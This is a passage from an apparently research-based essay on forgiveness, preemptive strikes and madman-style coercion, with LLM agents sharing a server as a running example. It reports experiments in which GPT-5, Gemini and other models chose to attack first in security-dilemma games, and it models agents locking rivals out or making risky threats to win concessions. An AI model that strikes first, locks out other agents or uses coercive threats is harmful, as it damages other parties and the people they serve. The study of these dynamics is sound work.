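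Once a person had defected, GPT-5.2 retaliated almost every time, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in about six cases out of ten it continued until the game ended. People retaliated less often and for a shorter time. Anwar and Georgalos see this as consistent with Akata and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-4 was unforgiving after a single defection, although other early studies, including one by Fontana and colleagues, found language models more cooperative than people. Long retaliation does not necessarily mean that GPT-5.2 was unforgiving, because tit-for-tat also keeps defecting for as long as its partner does, and without chat the estimated share of grim trigger in the model's play was under 8 per cent.

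This game had no random errors, so it can't show how GPT-5.2 would respond to one. If the model kept playing tit-for-tat in a noisy game, the average payoff for two copies playing each other would drift towards the 2.25 calculated above. But the model might become more lenient if its instructions mentioned errors, as the Harvard participants did once they knew errors happened.

The experiment suggests that talking can partly substitute for forgiveness. A single chat before the game raised people's cooperation with the model from 49 to 84 per cent, and further chats before every round added less than one percentage point. Anwar and Georgalos think that one chat was enough because the model was predictable: it opened cooperatively, did what it had said it would and rarely defected first, so cooperation seldom needed repair. They didn't vary its predictability, so this is a conjecture. When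 people could chat before every round, they also seemed to cooperate unconditionally more often with the model than with another person (an estimated 40 per cent against 15). But only about one round in six followed a defection, and we can't tell from the other rounds whether someone was cooperating unconditionally or would have retaliated.

Chat would help more with a partner that makes mistakes. B's agent could report that it had deleted the wrong table, so A would not have to infer the cause from a series of defections. However, a hostile agent could send the same message without giving anything up. A's agent would have better grounds to believe the message if B's agent also restored the table or gave up some of its own space, as a contrite player does when it accepts one round of punishment.

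## Fear of attack and the incentive to strike first

Forgiveness is useful only if there is a next round, and there may not be one on the shared server. Suppose the first agent to change the passwords keeps the whole server and locks the other out permanently. A's agent must then act before it knows what B's agent will do, and it may attack an agent it would have preferred to share with.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could drive each other into a war that neither wanted. He had nuclear war in mind, but four premises are enough to state the argument for any two agents:

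1. Each side prefers peace to attacking a side that would have stayed peaceful.
2. Each side would rather strike first than let the other strike first.
3. Neither side can be certain that the other won't attack.
4. Each side knows that the other is in the same position.

The first premise rules out greed, and the second gives even a peaceful agent a reason to attack if it expects an attack. The third supplies some initial risk, whatever the source of unpredictability, and the fourth allows that risk to grow. A might attack out of fear, so B has a reason to fear A even if it thinks A means well. A can work this out, which gives it a further reason to fear B. Schelling called this a "multiplier" effect.

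In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) writes that a war could begin inadvertently through, among other things, accidents, false alarms, panic or "a correct apprehension of the enemy's misapprehension of ours". He expected the danger to rise in a crisis, when each side has reason to react quickly because it thinks the other may strike first. A calm agent that finds a database table missing can check the logs, but one that fears an attack may think it has no time to. Schelling also saw that one side can use this shared danger to threaten the other into yielding.

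Fear that the other side will attack out of fear raises the risk of attack only if that risk is already high enough to make some otherwise peaceful agent attack. Suppose each of two agents, A and B, has a 5 per cent chance of being a committed attacker, and otherwise attacks only if it puts the risk of being attacked above 10 per cent. If A is peaceful, it sees a 5 per cent risk and does not attack. B can work this out, so its own estimate of the risk stays at 5 per cent. If both agents expected an attack, they would both attack and both turn out to be right, but the initial 5 per cent risk gives them no reason to expect one.

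### When striking first pays

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, turned the problem into a laboratory game. Two strangers each receive 1,500 yen and see a red button. If neither presses it before time runs out, both keep their money. If one presses first, that player pays 100 yen, and the other loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press the button to retaliate.

Let q be the probability that the other player presses. A player who is sure of being faster keeps 1,400 yen by pressing. Waiting leaves 1,500 yen if the other player also waits and 500 if not, an average of 1,500 − 1,000q. Pressing is therefore better if

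1,400 > 1,500 − 1,000q, which means q > 100/1,000 = 0.1.

The threshold is the cost of striking divided by the damage that a strike does. The size of the endowment doesn't matter.

The assumption that a player will be faster is strong, because almost everyone who pressed in the original experiment did so within the first second. If two players who both press are equally likely to be first, each can expect (1,400 + 500)/2 = 950 yen. Pressing then earns 1,400 − 450q on average, and the threshold rises to 100/550, or about 18 per cent, which is still low. A player who is 80 per cent sure that the other is peaceful should attack, so an agent needs to become only slightly harder to predict to give others a reason to strike it first.

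The race also matters for a player who has no idea what q is and follows maximin. If its strike is sure to land first, striking guarantees 1,400 yen and waiting only 500, so it strikes. If it might lose the race, the worst outcome is 500 yen either way, and maximin favours neither choice.

An agent can make a first strike less attractive, for itself or for the other side, by changing the payoffs. If backups reduce the harm to A of losing access from 1,000 to 200, A's threshold rises from 10 to 50 per cent. B can protect itself by making sure that it could retaliate. If B would retaliate with probability r after A's strike, A's expected loss from striking is 100 + 1,000r, and its threshold becomes 0.1 + r. Once r is above 0.9, A never benefits from striking first. Nuclear planners applied the same idea when they put missiles in underground silos and on submarines so that the missiles could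 survive a surprise attack. For the same reason, an agent that could easily be disabled is at greater risk from a neighbour that fears attack.

### How fear spreads

Agents have different thresholds. Some have more to lose, some dislike attacking, and some would attack in any case. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström model such differences between two players who are deciding whether to acquire new weapons. Each player knows its own inclination to arm but not the other's. Nearly all types of player would prefer that neither side armed, but a small minority would arm whatever the other did. Under certain conditions, this minority is enough to make every type arm in the only equilibrium (a situation in which no player could do better by changing its decision alone).

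A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 5 per cent of agents always attack, and each of the rest attacks if it expects the share of attackers to exceed its personal threshold. If those thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the agents expect a share x to attack, the share that actually attacks is

0.05 + 0.95x.

At first only the committed 5 per cent attack. Agents with thresholds below 5 per cent foresee this and join them, which brings the total to 9.75 per cent. Agents with slightly higher thresholds then join too, and the share rises to 14.3 per cent, then 18.5 per cent. At each step, one in twenty of the remaining peaceful agents changes its mind. The share passes one half at the fourteenth step and stops rising only when everyone attacks. These are steps of reasoning, so the agents could go through all of them before anyone attacks.

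Suppose instead that the thresholds are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1. No agent would attack because of a 5 per cent risk, so the share stays at 5 per cent. A scare would also die out if agents had time to think it through. If a rumour made everyone expect 60 per cent to attack, 52.5 per cent would have reason to do so. If agents foresaw that, only 43.6 per cent would still have reason to attack, and repeating this reasoning would lower the share to 33.0, 20.5, 5.5 and finally 5 per cent. But if they acted on the rumour at once, more than half would attack before they could correct the mistake.

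The average threshold is not much lower in the first population (0.5) than in the second (0.6). The more important difference is that about a fifth of the agents in the first population have thresholds below 0.2, so fear of a few aggressors leads them to attack, which makes everyone else afraid too. In the second population, a small increase in the number of committed attackers can also lead everyone to attack. Nobody else would join in if 19 per cent of agents were committed attackers, but at 21 per cent the most nervous of the others would, and their attacks would draw in the rest. A small change in how many agents seem dangerous can therefore have almost no effect or a very large one, depending on where the thresholds lie.

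In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2010), Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel find that more weapons favour peace when both sides know the same facts. When their information differs slightly, so that neither can be sure how things look to the other, more weapons can make peace harder to sustain. In the preemptive strike game, the more damaging a strike is, the smaller the risk of attack needed to justify striking first. If the damage rose from 1,000 to 2,000 yen in a game with a larger endowment, a 5 per cent risk would be enough.

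Baliga and Sjöström found that if few enough players would arm whatever the other side does, exchanging messages that don't directly affect payoffs can make an arms race very unlikely.

### Fear or spite

An attacker in the preemptive strike game finishes with 1,400 yen and the victim with 500. People might therefore attack out of fear or to come out ahead. To separate the two motives, Simunovic and colleagues ran a version in which only one player had a button to attack with. This player could still come out ahead but had nothing to fear. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) reports that half of the participants pressed the button when both players had one, but only one of 26 did when the other player had none. The samples were small, but the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

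Both players would have done better if neither had pressed, but half of them did press, so a player who correctly foresaw this was right to attack. Waiting cost 500 yen on average. In an even race, pressing cost at most about 550 yen against someone who also pressed, and 325 yen averaged over all opponents. Simunovic's thesis on these studies, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, argues instead that the players had no reasonable expectation of an attack and that staying passive was clearly the better choice.

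Mifune and colleagues repeated the two-button game with 176 students in Japan, using an endowment of 1,000 yen and damage of 500. These amounts raise the threshold for striking first to 20 per cent for a player who is sure of being first and to 33 per cent in an even race. Only 19.3 per cent pressed the button. At that rate, waiting was the better choice this time, because it cost 96.5 yen on average, slightly less than the 100 yen cost of a successful strike.

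The students' answers to a questionnaire also suggest that attackers acted out of fear. On a seven-point scale, those who had pressed rated their earlier worry that the other player would press first at 5.5 on average, compared with 3.7 for those who had waited. When asked how satisfied they would be with different outcomes, 157 of the 176 students preferred mutual restraint to a successful attack. Of the 34 attackers, only five preferred the successful attack. But the students answered after learning how the game ended, so some attackers may have been justifying what they had done.

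A later experiment in China makes it less clear that fear explains nearly all attacks. Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, found that 56.5 per cent of players pressed the button when both players had one, but so did 32.4 per cent of those whose opponent had none. The threat of attack added about 24 percentage points, compared with 46 in the original experiment. Spite could explain the attacks on harmless opponents, but so could the instructions, which asked players to protect their capital and described the button as a way to stop the other player from causing a loss. Players who took this literally might have pressed the button even when their opponent could not attack.

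The same players then faced the decision again with a blue button added, which cost both sides 10 coins and prevented any further attack, without the 100 coins of damage done by the red button. When both sides could attack, 46.4 per cent chose blue and only 13.0 per cent red. Most of those who had attacked when they had no other way to protect themselves seem to have wanted safety more than they wanted to hurt the other player. Similarly, an agent on a shared server might be content to freeze both sides' permissions, if it could, instead of locking the other agent out.

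### Groups, nationality and emotion

Whether a stranger belonged to the same artificial group made no difference to how often people attacked in these experiments, although people might be expected to fear members of another group more. In Mifune and colleagues' replication, the researchers sorted students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky, and the attack rate was 19.3 per cent against both groups.

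Real nationalities did matter for some players. In *War or Peace?* (Jing, Gries and colleagues, 2017), American, Chinese and Japanese students played against an anonymous person from each country. Chinese students attacked Japanese opponents 20 percentage points more often than Chinese opponents, and Japanese students attacked Chinese opponents 25 points more often than Japanese opponents. American students attacked all three nationalities about equally often.

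Students who expected more attacks from foreigners were more likely to attack them. On average, Chinese students expected 45 per cent of Japanese players to attack but only 34 per cent of other Chinese. Americans expected about half the players of every nationality to attack. These forecasts are all well above the thresholds in the game, which were 10 to 14 per cent for a player sure of striking first and 18 to 25 per cent in an even race. A player who believed the average forecast and cared only about money should therefore always have attacked, but attacks were often less common than players expected. Jing and colleagues suggest that some players held back out of fairness and moral scruples. Players gave their forecasts after playing, so here too some may have adjusted their answers to fit their actions.

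Jing and colleagues showed 127 American adults one of two television interviews about economic relations between the United States and China, to change what they thought of their opponents. After the more hostile interview, Americans attacked Chinese opponents 13 percentage points more often than Japanese ones. After the friendlier interview, the gap was 3 points and could have been due to chance. The difference between the two gaps was only marginally significant. Americans who saw the hostile interview also expected more Chinese players to attack (59 per cent, compared with 51), but the researchers linked the extra attacks to anger about China's rise and found no link with distrust. A threatening picture of an opponent may therefore lead to attacks by making people angry as well as afraid.

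In another experiment, groups seem to have feared their opponent's fear. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, had individuals and groups of three play against one another after five minutes to think or discuss. About 40 per cent of individuals attacked other individuals, and the rate was similar when individuals faced groups or groups faced groups. Groups that faced a lone individual attacked about twice as often. The researchers had predicted that both individuals and groups would attack more when they faced a group.

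One explanation the researchers offer is that the groups expected a lone opponent to be frightened and therefore to strike first. This is the fear of fear that Schelling described. The expectation would have been mistaken, since individuals were no more likely to attack groups than to attack other individuals. The other explanation is that groups had more to lose, because a strike on a group cost each of its three members 400 yen, while a strike on an individual cost 400 yen in total. The researchers did not measure what the groups expected, so they could not choose between the two explanations.

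People can also become more or less ready to attack while the game stays the same. Kawada, Nagasawa and colleagues (2019), in *Vasopressin enhances human preemptive strike in both males and females*, gave participants a nasal spray containing either salt water or vasopressin, a hormone involved in territorial defence in other animals. In one-on-one games, 14.1 per cent attacked after salt water and 31.0 per cent after vasopressin. The experiment doesn't show whether the hormone made people expect more attacks or made them more willing to attack at a given level of risk.

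The evidence on emotions is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that players reported more fear, and also more hope, when their opponent could attack. Players who reported more fear attacked more often. Hope appeared to reduce attacks in one analysis but had no significant effect in a simpler one. According to Liu and colleagues, an earlier study by Nir Halevy found that hope reduced preemptive strikes but found no direct evidence that fear increased them. Liu and colleagues asked about emotions only after players had decided, so the reported fear may partly be a result of the decision.

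The experiments used different stakes, so it is possible to compare their attack rates with the thresholds that the payoffs imply.

| Experiment | Cost of striking | Damage | Threshold if sure to be first | Threshold in an even race | Players who struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, 2013 | 100 yen | 1,000 yen | 10% | 18% | 50% and 30% (two studies) |
| Liu and colleagues, 2022 | 10 coins | 100 coins | 10% | 10% | 57% |
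| Mifune and colleagues, 2017 | 100 yen | 500 yen | 20% | 33% | 19% |
| Mifune and colleagues, 2016 (individuals) | 100 yen | 400 yen | 25% | 40% | about 40% |
| Kawada and colleagues, 2019 (salt water) | 700 yen | 2,500 yen | 28% | 44% | 14% |

Under Liu and colleagues' published rules, both players lost only 10 coins if both pressed, so it made no difference who pressed first. Attacks were most common where the threshold was lowest and least common where it was highest, as the theory predicts, but the 2016 experiment does not fit this pattern. The experiments also differed in country, wording and time to think, any of which could have affected the results. A better test would vary only the damage, as Mifune and colleagues propose in their 2017 paper.

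### AI agents in a security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, put AI agents in a repeated version. In each round, two agents running on the same model chose at the same time between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes without giving numbers. Attacking a passive opponent was best, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked was worst. Games lasted at most ten rounds, but the agents knew only that the number of rounds was unknown.

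Chupilkin also ran the game with three agents, with a known end after ten rounds, and with messages. Each of four models played each version 20 times, making 320 games in all. The table gives the share of games that ended in an attack.

| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
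| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

In the basic game, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first round. GPT-5 explained one by writing that "the maximin, risk-dominant choice in period 1 is to ATTACK". This follows from the ranking of outcomes. An agent that attacks gets the best or third-best outcome, while one that does nothing gets the second-best or the worst. The prompt contained no payoffs from which to calculate a threshold and no information about the other agent, so a cautious agent had little besides the ranking on which to base its choice. Claude Sonnet had the same information but never attacked, reasoning that a long run of peaceful rounds could be worth more than one successful attack.

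Schelling's first premise does not hold in this game, so the 65 per cent cannot be read as a measure of fear. Attacking a peaceful opponent was the best outcome, so greed was reason enough to attack. In the preemptive strike game, by contrast, attacking a peaceful opponent earns 100 yen less than leaving it alone. GPT-5's stated reasoning in the three-agent game was that attacking would bring the best outcome if the others did nothing and avoid the worst if they attacked, which combines greed and fear. Within a single round, as in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent does better by attacking however likely the other is to attack, and only the prospect of further rounds gives it a reason to hold back. Chupilkin could have separated the two motives by letting only one agent attack, as Simunovic and colleagues did, or by making mutual restraint the best outcome.

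The games with a known end show that agents may attack even when they can predict each other well. An agent that knows round ten is the last has no reason to hold back in that round. If both agents will attack in round ten, restraint in round nine gains nothing, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Gemini and GPT-5 wrote out this reasoning. All 80 games ended in an attack, 60 of them in the first round, even though the agents could predict their opponent better than in the basic game.

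Adding a third agent increased the share of games that ended in an attack, partly because there were more agents that could attack. If each model's agents had attacked as often as in the basic game, about 71 per cent of three-agent games would have ended in an attack, but 81.3 per cent did. Individual agents also became more likely to attack, perhaps because each had two possible attackers to worry about. In the basic game, 79 of 160 agents attacked (49 per cent), compared with 149 of 240 (62 per cent) in the three-agent game.

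Chupilkin concludes that messages reduced conflict by letting agents signal their intentions and respond to each other's restraint, but the timing of the attacks suggests another cause. An agent could read a message only in the round after the other had sent it, and 33 of the 34 attacks in the version with messages came in the first round. The messages' content therefore can't account for the drop in first-round attacks. After a peaceful first round, peace broke down in only one of 29 games without messages and one of 47 with them. A likelier cause of the drop is the prompt, since an agent that has to write something its counterpart will read may think more about cooperation. Chupilkin's experiment does not test Baliga and Sjöström's result, which concerns messages that players exchange before they decide.

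The agents' written reasons are also weaker evidence than they seem. Chupilkin classified 27.9 per cent of the entries in the basic game and 34.4 per cent in the three-agent game as precautionary or preemptive. But each agent wrote one entry per round, so a peaceful game produced ten times as many entries as one that ended in the first round. The percentages therefore mostly describe agents that did not attack. Chupilkin also notes that the models wrote the entries under instructions, and that the entries may not reveal what caused the choice.

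The known end made opponents easier to predict only because it removed their reason to hold back. None of the four versions varied what an agent knew about its opponent before the first round. A direct test could use the payoffs of the preemptive strike game and vary what agents are told about their opponents. The first group would be told that the opponent had attacked in 5 of its last 100 encounters, the second that it had attacked in 20, and the third would be told nothing. If the third group attacked as often as the second, its agents would be treating an unknown opponent like one known to be dangerous.

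### Agents that nobody has seen

All the games so far end with the first attack, so the attacker never faces anyone who saw it. On a real network, A's agent may know about B's agent but not about a third agent, run by firm C, that is watching both. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (September 2026) asks whether striking first still makes sense when there may be such an observer. The title alludes to the "Dark Forest" argument, best known from fiction about alien civilisations, which holds that a civilisation should immediately destroy any other it detects.

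In Dam's model, an agent that wants to survive for as long as possible has located one other agent and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The first agent can never be sure that it has detected every agent nearby. Undetected agents may attack it, help it or strike the agent it has located, and their response may depend on what it does.

In the most favourable case for striking, A knows that B will attack it in every later step. A also has a 10 per cent risk of failing for some other reason in each step. A's strike would have a 90 per cent chance of destroying B, while each attack by B would have a 99 per cent chance of destroying A. If nobody else acts, then over the first step and two later ones, A can expect to be present at the start of 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, a gain of 0.72 steps from striking.

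But suppose C would destroy B before B could attack, and would then help A if A had done nothing but attack A if A had struck. In that case A does better to wait, even though everything it believed about B was correct. Dam calculates how much probability A can give to unseen agents acting before some belief about what they would do makes waiting better. If m is the gain from striking when nobody else acts, a is the chance of getting through a step without an attack and n is the number of later steps, the limit is

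m / (m + a(n − 1)) = 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9) ≈ 0.445.

The limit falls to 0.398 over six later steps and to 0.039 over two hundred, because unseen agents have more time to help or harm A. When A assumes nothing about these agents, the limit is below one half for every course of action, unless A knows that all its other options would destroy it.

Above the limit, some beliefs about the unseen agents favour waiting, but others still favour a strike. A therefore need not refrain from striking whenever it thinks an unseen agent is more likely than not to act. C might do nothing that depends on A's choice, or it might even reward A for removing a menace. Showing that B is dangerous is not enough to justify striking first, because the case also needs an assumption about who else might respond. A case for collaborating or doing nothing needs such an assumption too, although collaboration can be more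 robust. If A knows B completely and can assume that no unseen agent would help it, the limit for collaboration can approach one, while the limit for striking stays below one half.

Dam's result is a theorem about an agent that cares only about survival, and nobody has tested whether AI agents reason this way. But it suggests why Chupilkin's third agent made attacks more common. That agent could attack first but never respond to an attack, because an attack ended the game. If C's agent could cut off any agent that locked another out, its presence would give A's agent a reason to hold back as well as a reason to be afraid.

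## When unpredictability makes others back down

An agent that fears an attack can protect itself by attacking first in the preemptive strike game, but in chicken it does better to yield, because a fight is the worst outcome for both sides. Suppose the agents of firms A and B want the same block of storage on a shared server, and writing to it at the same time would corrupt all of both firms' tables. If B's agent seems likely to go ahead regardless, A's agent has a reason to give up the block. But firm B would lose its tables too, so A's agent may think B's agent is bluffing.

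### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling's solution to this problem was a threat whose outcome the person making it does not fully control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, retell his example of two mountain climbers on one rope. If one climber threatens to jump unless the other gives him something, the threat isn't credible, because both would die. But he can move nearer the edge or take one foot off the rock, and then an accident could kill them both without anyone choosing it. An essay on History News Network makes the same point with two people on a cliff, where a threat to drag both of them over is not credible but a threat to take a 60 per cent chance of it might be.

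Suppose that losing all its tables would cost either firm 1,000, and that the block is worth 50 to A and 80 to B. If B's agent threatened to write to the block for certain, it would be threatening to lose 1,000 for the sake of 80. If it instead started a process with a 6 per cent chance of corrupting everything if A held on to the block, each firm's expected loss from A holding on would be 60, which is more than the block is worth to A but less than it is worth to B. A will accept a risk of up to 5 per cent (50/1,000) and B up to 8 per cent (80/1,000), so B can raise the risk to a level that A won't accept. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Schwartz and Horowitz quote, Schelling called nuclear contests of this kind a "competition in risk taking". If both firms valued the block at 80, neither would have this advantage, and the risk might climb to 8 per cent before either gave in.

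The threat works only if B's agent can't call off the danger at the last moment, because A would expect it to. This kind of threat also differs from the mixed strategy of raiding on random nights. A raider gains by hiding when it will act, whereas an agent making a chance-based threat wants the other side to know how large the risk is. A tendency to make mistakes ruins cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it can be an advantage in chicken because others have reason to give in to an agent that might harm both sides by accident.

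### The condition for yielding

Let p be the probability of disaster if A refuses and p′ the probability if it yields. Let L be A's loss from the disaster and c the cost of yielding. Refusing costs A an average of pL, and yielding costs c + p′L, so A should yield if

(p − p′) × L > c.

The left side is the reduction in risk multiplied by the size of the loss. The table applies this to four versions of B's agent, with L = 1,000 and c = 50.

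| B's agent | Risk if A refuses | Risk if A yields | Expected loss avoided by yielding | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous only when refused | 10% | 0% | 100 | Yield |
| Nearly as dangerous either way | 10% | 8% | 20 | Refuse |
| Much more dangerous, but either way | 30% | 28% | 20 | Refuse |
| Unaffected by what A does | 10% | 10% | 0 | Refuse |

The agent in the third row is three times as dangerous as the one in the first, yet A has less reason to give it anything. Erratic behaviour wins concessions only if conceding makes the other side safer. The payoff table for chicken doesn't show this condition, because a driver who swerves is always safe. If A would still be in danger after yielding, it would do better to spend the 50 on backups, move its tables elsewhere or try to disable B's agent.

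Conceding can also invite further demands. Suppose that each concession leads to another demand of the same size with probability r. If A always yields, its expected total loss is 50/(1 − r). If refusing once would end the demands at an expected loss of 100, A should yield only if r is below one half. Yielding would be worse for A if each block it gave up also made B's agent stronger in the next dispute.

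### The madman theory

In March 1959 Daniel Ellsberg, then a young nuclear strategist, gave a lecture in Boston called "The Political Uses of Madness". McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, credits it with the first full statement of what people now call the madman theory. Ellsberg imagined a blackmailer who threatens another state with a war that would ruin them both unless it meets his demand. A sane blackmailer would be bluffing, so the threat is more believable if he is "convincingly mad".

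Ellsberg described two kinds of blackmailer. One seems indifferent to the costs of war, or unwilling to accept anything short of total victory, but is perfectly consistent. The other seems unpredictable, "at least 1% likely to do anything". With the numbers from the server example, a 1 per cent risk would win only concessions worth less than 10. It could win far more where the disaster was nuclear war, and Ellsberg thought unpredictability most useful against a target that would tolerate only a very small risk. But someone who is 1 per cent likely to do anything is also 1 per cent likely to attack a victim who has complied, and if the risk is the same either way, the victim gains nothing by complying.

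Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about America's adversaries, not as advice. Richard Nixon nevertheless adopted a similar idea, and the name comes from him. According to his aide H. R. Haldeman, Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he might do anything to end the war. Latham (2026) describes a revival of the approach in American foreign policy, with threats of tariffs and military force made one day and dropped the next.

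McManus's own contribution was to distinguish kinds of perceived madness. She asks whether a leader calculates rationally from extreme preferences or sometimes doesn't weigh consequences, for example in a rage. She also asks whether the madness is limited to particular issues or provocations.

| How opponents see the leader | When they expect an attack | Predicted effect on coercion | McManus's case |
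|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme preferences on one issue | If they refuse on that issue | Helpful | Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis |
| Irrational when provoked | Possibly, if they refuse | Potentially helpful | Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis |
| Extreme preferences on everything | Sooner or later, whatever they concede | Harmful | Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush |
| Irrational without provocation | At any time | Harmful | Qaddafi against Reagan |

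These predictions fit the condition for yielding, because madness limited to one issue raises the risk of refusing but leaves the risk after a concession low, while general madness raises both. McManus also expects predictable extremism to win more than outbursts do, so the most effective "madman" is quite easy to predict. For example, a target that would lose 1,000 in a war should concede anything worth less than 1,000 if refusing would certainly bring war, but no more than 200 if a leader's temper made war only 20 per cent likely.

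The Sudetenland case shows how a target's beliefs about the future can affect whether it backs down. In September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, called Hitler "half mad", but after meeting him he told his cabinet that he had seen no signs of insanity. McManus argues that Britain gave way partly because officials believed, or hoped, that Hitler's extreme aims were limited to uniting Germans. Her four cases illustrate the theory but can't test it, because she chose leaders who fitted each type and other factors also affected the outcomes.

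### Pretending to be obstinate

In bargaining models, an agent that would back down if refused can still win concessions if the other side sees a small chance that it is obstinate. Suppose obstinate agents demand the block and never give in, while ordinary agents make the same demand but back down if A refuses. A loses 1,000 by refusing an obstinate agent, nothing by refusing an ordinary one, and 50 by yielding to either. A should therefore yield if it thinks the chance that the agent is obstinate is above 5 per cent. If 6 in 100 agents are obstinate and A cannot tell which, the 94 ordinary agents can also get the block by demanding it.

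If one agent in a hundred is obstinate and 19 ordinary agents imitate it, 5 per cent of those making demands are obstinate. If more imitate it, that share falls below 5 per cent and A does better to refuse every demand. Most will then back down, but the obstinate one will not, and A will suffer the disaster. Bluffing can therefore lead to disaster even when A responds correctly to the evidence.

Holding out can make a bluff more convincing. Suppose that all hundred agents make the demand, that disaster follows only if neither side has given in after a week, and that half of the remaining ordinary agents give up each day. The probability that an agent still holding out is obstinate rises from 1 per cent to 2.0, 3.9 and then 7.5 per cent, so A should yield after three days. But ordinary agents can foresee this, so more of them will hold out. Each day of holding out is then weaker evidence of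 obstinacy, and A has to wait longer before it yields. Such models can produce long delays as well as concessions.

McManus summarises *War with Crazy Types* (2015), in which Avidit Acharya and Edoardo Grillo model a crazy player that makes unreasonable offers and takes the most aggressive option whenever it has a choice. In their model, a rational leader who fakes craziness does better on average in some cases but not all. A bluffer does much better to imitate an obstinate agent that wants one block and then stops than a crazy player that would attack again after a concession, because conceding to the crazy player makes nobody safer. McManus also describes a model by Andrew Little and Thomas Zeitzoff in which evolution favours "irrationally tough" types, which reject low offers even when fighting would be worse for them and so tend to get better offers. These results are all about imagined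 players, and McManus warns that they depend on narrow definitions of madness.

A bluffer also has to keep up the pretence. In the server example, obstinate agents never back down, so a single retreat proves that an agent is ordinary. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* applies similar reasoning to the American tariffs of 2025. Several governments offered to lower trade barriers, and Britain made some limited concessions. But Donald Trump paused the tariffs for 90 days before reaching any deal, and later cut those on China from 145 to 30 per cent without specific concessions in return. The article suggests that this showed he was less crazy than he wanted adversaries to think.

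### Leaders with a reputation for madness

Few leaders ever acquire a reputation for madness. In Good Authority, McManus writes that fewer than 8 per cent of leaders in office between 1986 and 2010 had ever been called insane in the press reports she searched, even in casual language, and under 2 per cent were called insane regularly. Leaders who act mad may still fail to convince anyone that they are. A review discussed in Lawfare lists this as the first recurring problem with madman strategies, partly because leaders establish their reputations early.

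McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, tested whether the reputation helps by comparing these press reports with records of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The study used 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders to examine how often a leader becomes the target of a dispute, and 759 disputes to examine whether the target responded in kind. McManus later corrected a coding error that affected all the main results, and the corrected estimates give little support to the madman theory.

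Other states were more likely to start disputes with leaders who had a reputation for madness. On average, a leader had a 0.7 per cent chance of starting a dispute with a given other leader in the period observed, usually a year. For a target facing that average risk, the corrected estimates imply an increase to about 1.1 per cent with a slight reputation for madness and about 6 per cent with a strong one. The result for strong reputations held up in McManus's many alternative tests. She controlled for how often leaders had recently started disputes themselves, but reckless leaders may provoke others in ways that measure doesn't capture, so the reputation itself may not have caused the disputes.

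Once a dispute had begun, targets responded in kind about 42 per cent of the time. The estimates imply that targets were less likely to back down when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness, responding in kind about 59 per cent of the time. However, only about 14 of the 759 disputes involved such a leader, and the effect disappeared when McManus measured reputations over five or ten years instead of one. A slight reputation for madness did seem to help leaders whose country held less than about 40 per cent of the two countries' combined military capabilities.

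McManus thinks the main problem is that perceived madmen can't credibly promise peace, but the evidence for this is mixed. If she is right, a reputation for madness should do the most harm to powerful leaders, since a powerful state can do more damage after its victim has made concessions. Once a dispute had begun, both strong and slight reputations for madness fitted this pattern. But for becoming a target in the first place, the corrected data showed that the reputation did more harm to weaker leaders. Perhaps other states attack weak leaders whom they consider mad because it is easier to deal with them early.

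### Anger in negotiations and madness in surveys

Experiments on negotiation are more favourable to unpredictability. Marwan Sinaceur and colleagues (2013), in *The Advantages of Being Unpredictable*, compared steady anger with anger that came and went. In one experiment, people negotiated face to face in pairs, with one member of each pair either expressing anger or alternating between anger and happiness. In another, participants received angry messages, happy messages or a mixture from a simulated opponent. A third used a written scenario. Sinaceur told INSEAD Knowledge that in all three, people conceded more to a negotiator who alternated between anger and another emotion than to one who was consistently angry.

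The researchers had expected this because they thought people would feel less in control of the outcome when facing an inconsistent negotiator. Both sides of the comparison involved anger, so anger alone can't explain the extra concessions. But the experiments did not vary whether a concession calmed the other negotiator, so they don't test whether yielding depends on that. The stakes were also much lower than in a war, since participants risked only the loss of a deal.

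Other accounts limit the finding in ways that are consistent with the condition. Rice Business notes that mood swings probably won't move a counterpart who already has an attractive offer from someone else. That person loses little if the talks collapse, so L is small. Rice Business also suggests a more measured approach to longer negotiations, in which people have time to learn whether concessions bring peace. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations* points out that nobody knows whether faking unpredictability works as well as the real thing.

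*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz, 2023) reports five survey experiments on perceived madness in leaders. It gave leaders limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, more than most earlier research had found, but also significant disadvantages at home. Voters want competence, so a leader with a reputation for madness can lose their support. Foreign governments that notice this may doubt that the leader can carry out a costly threat for long, and so have less reason to yield. Nixon avoided part of this problem by hiding his strategy from the American public.

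### Automated nuclear threats

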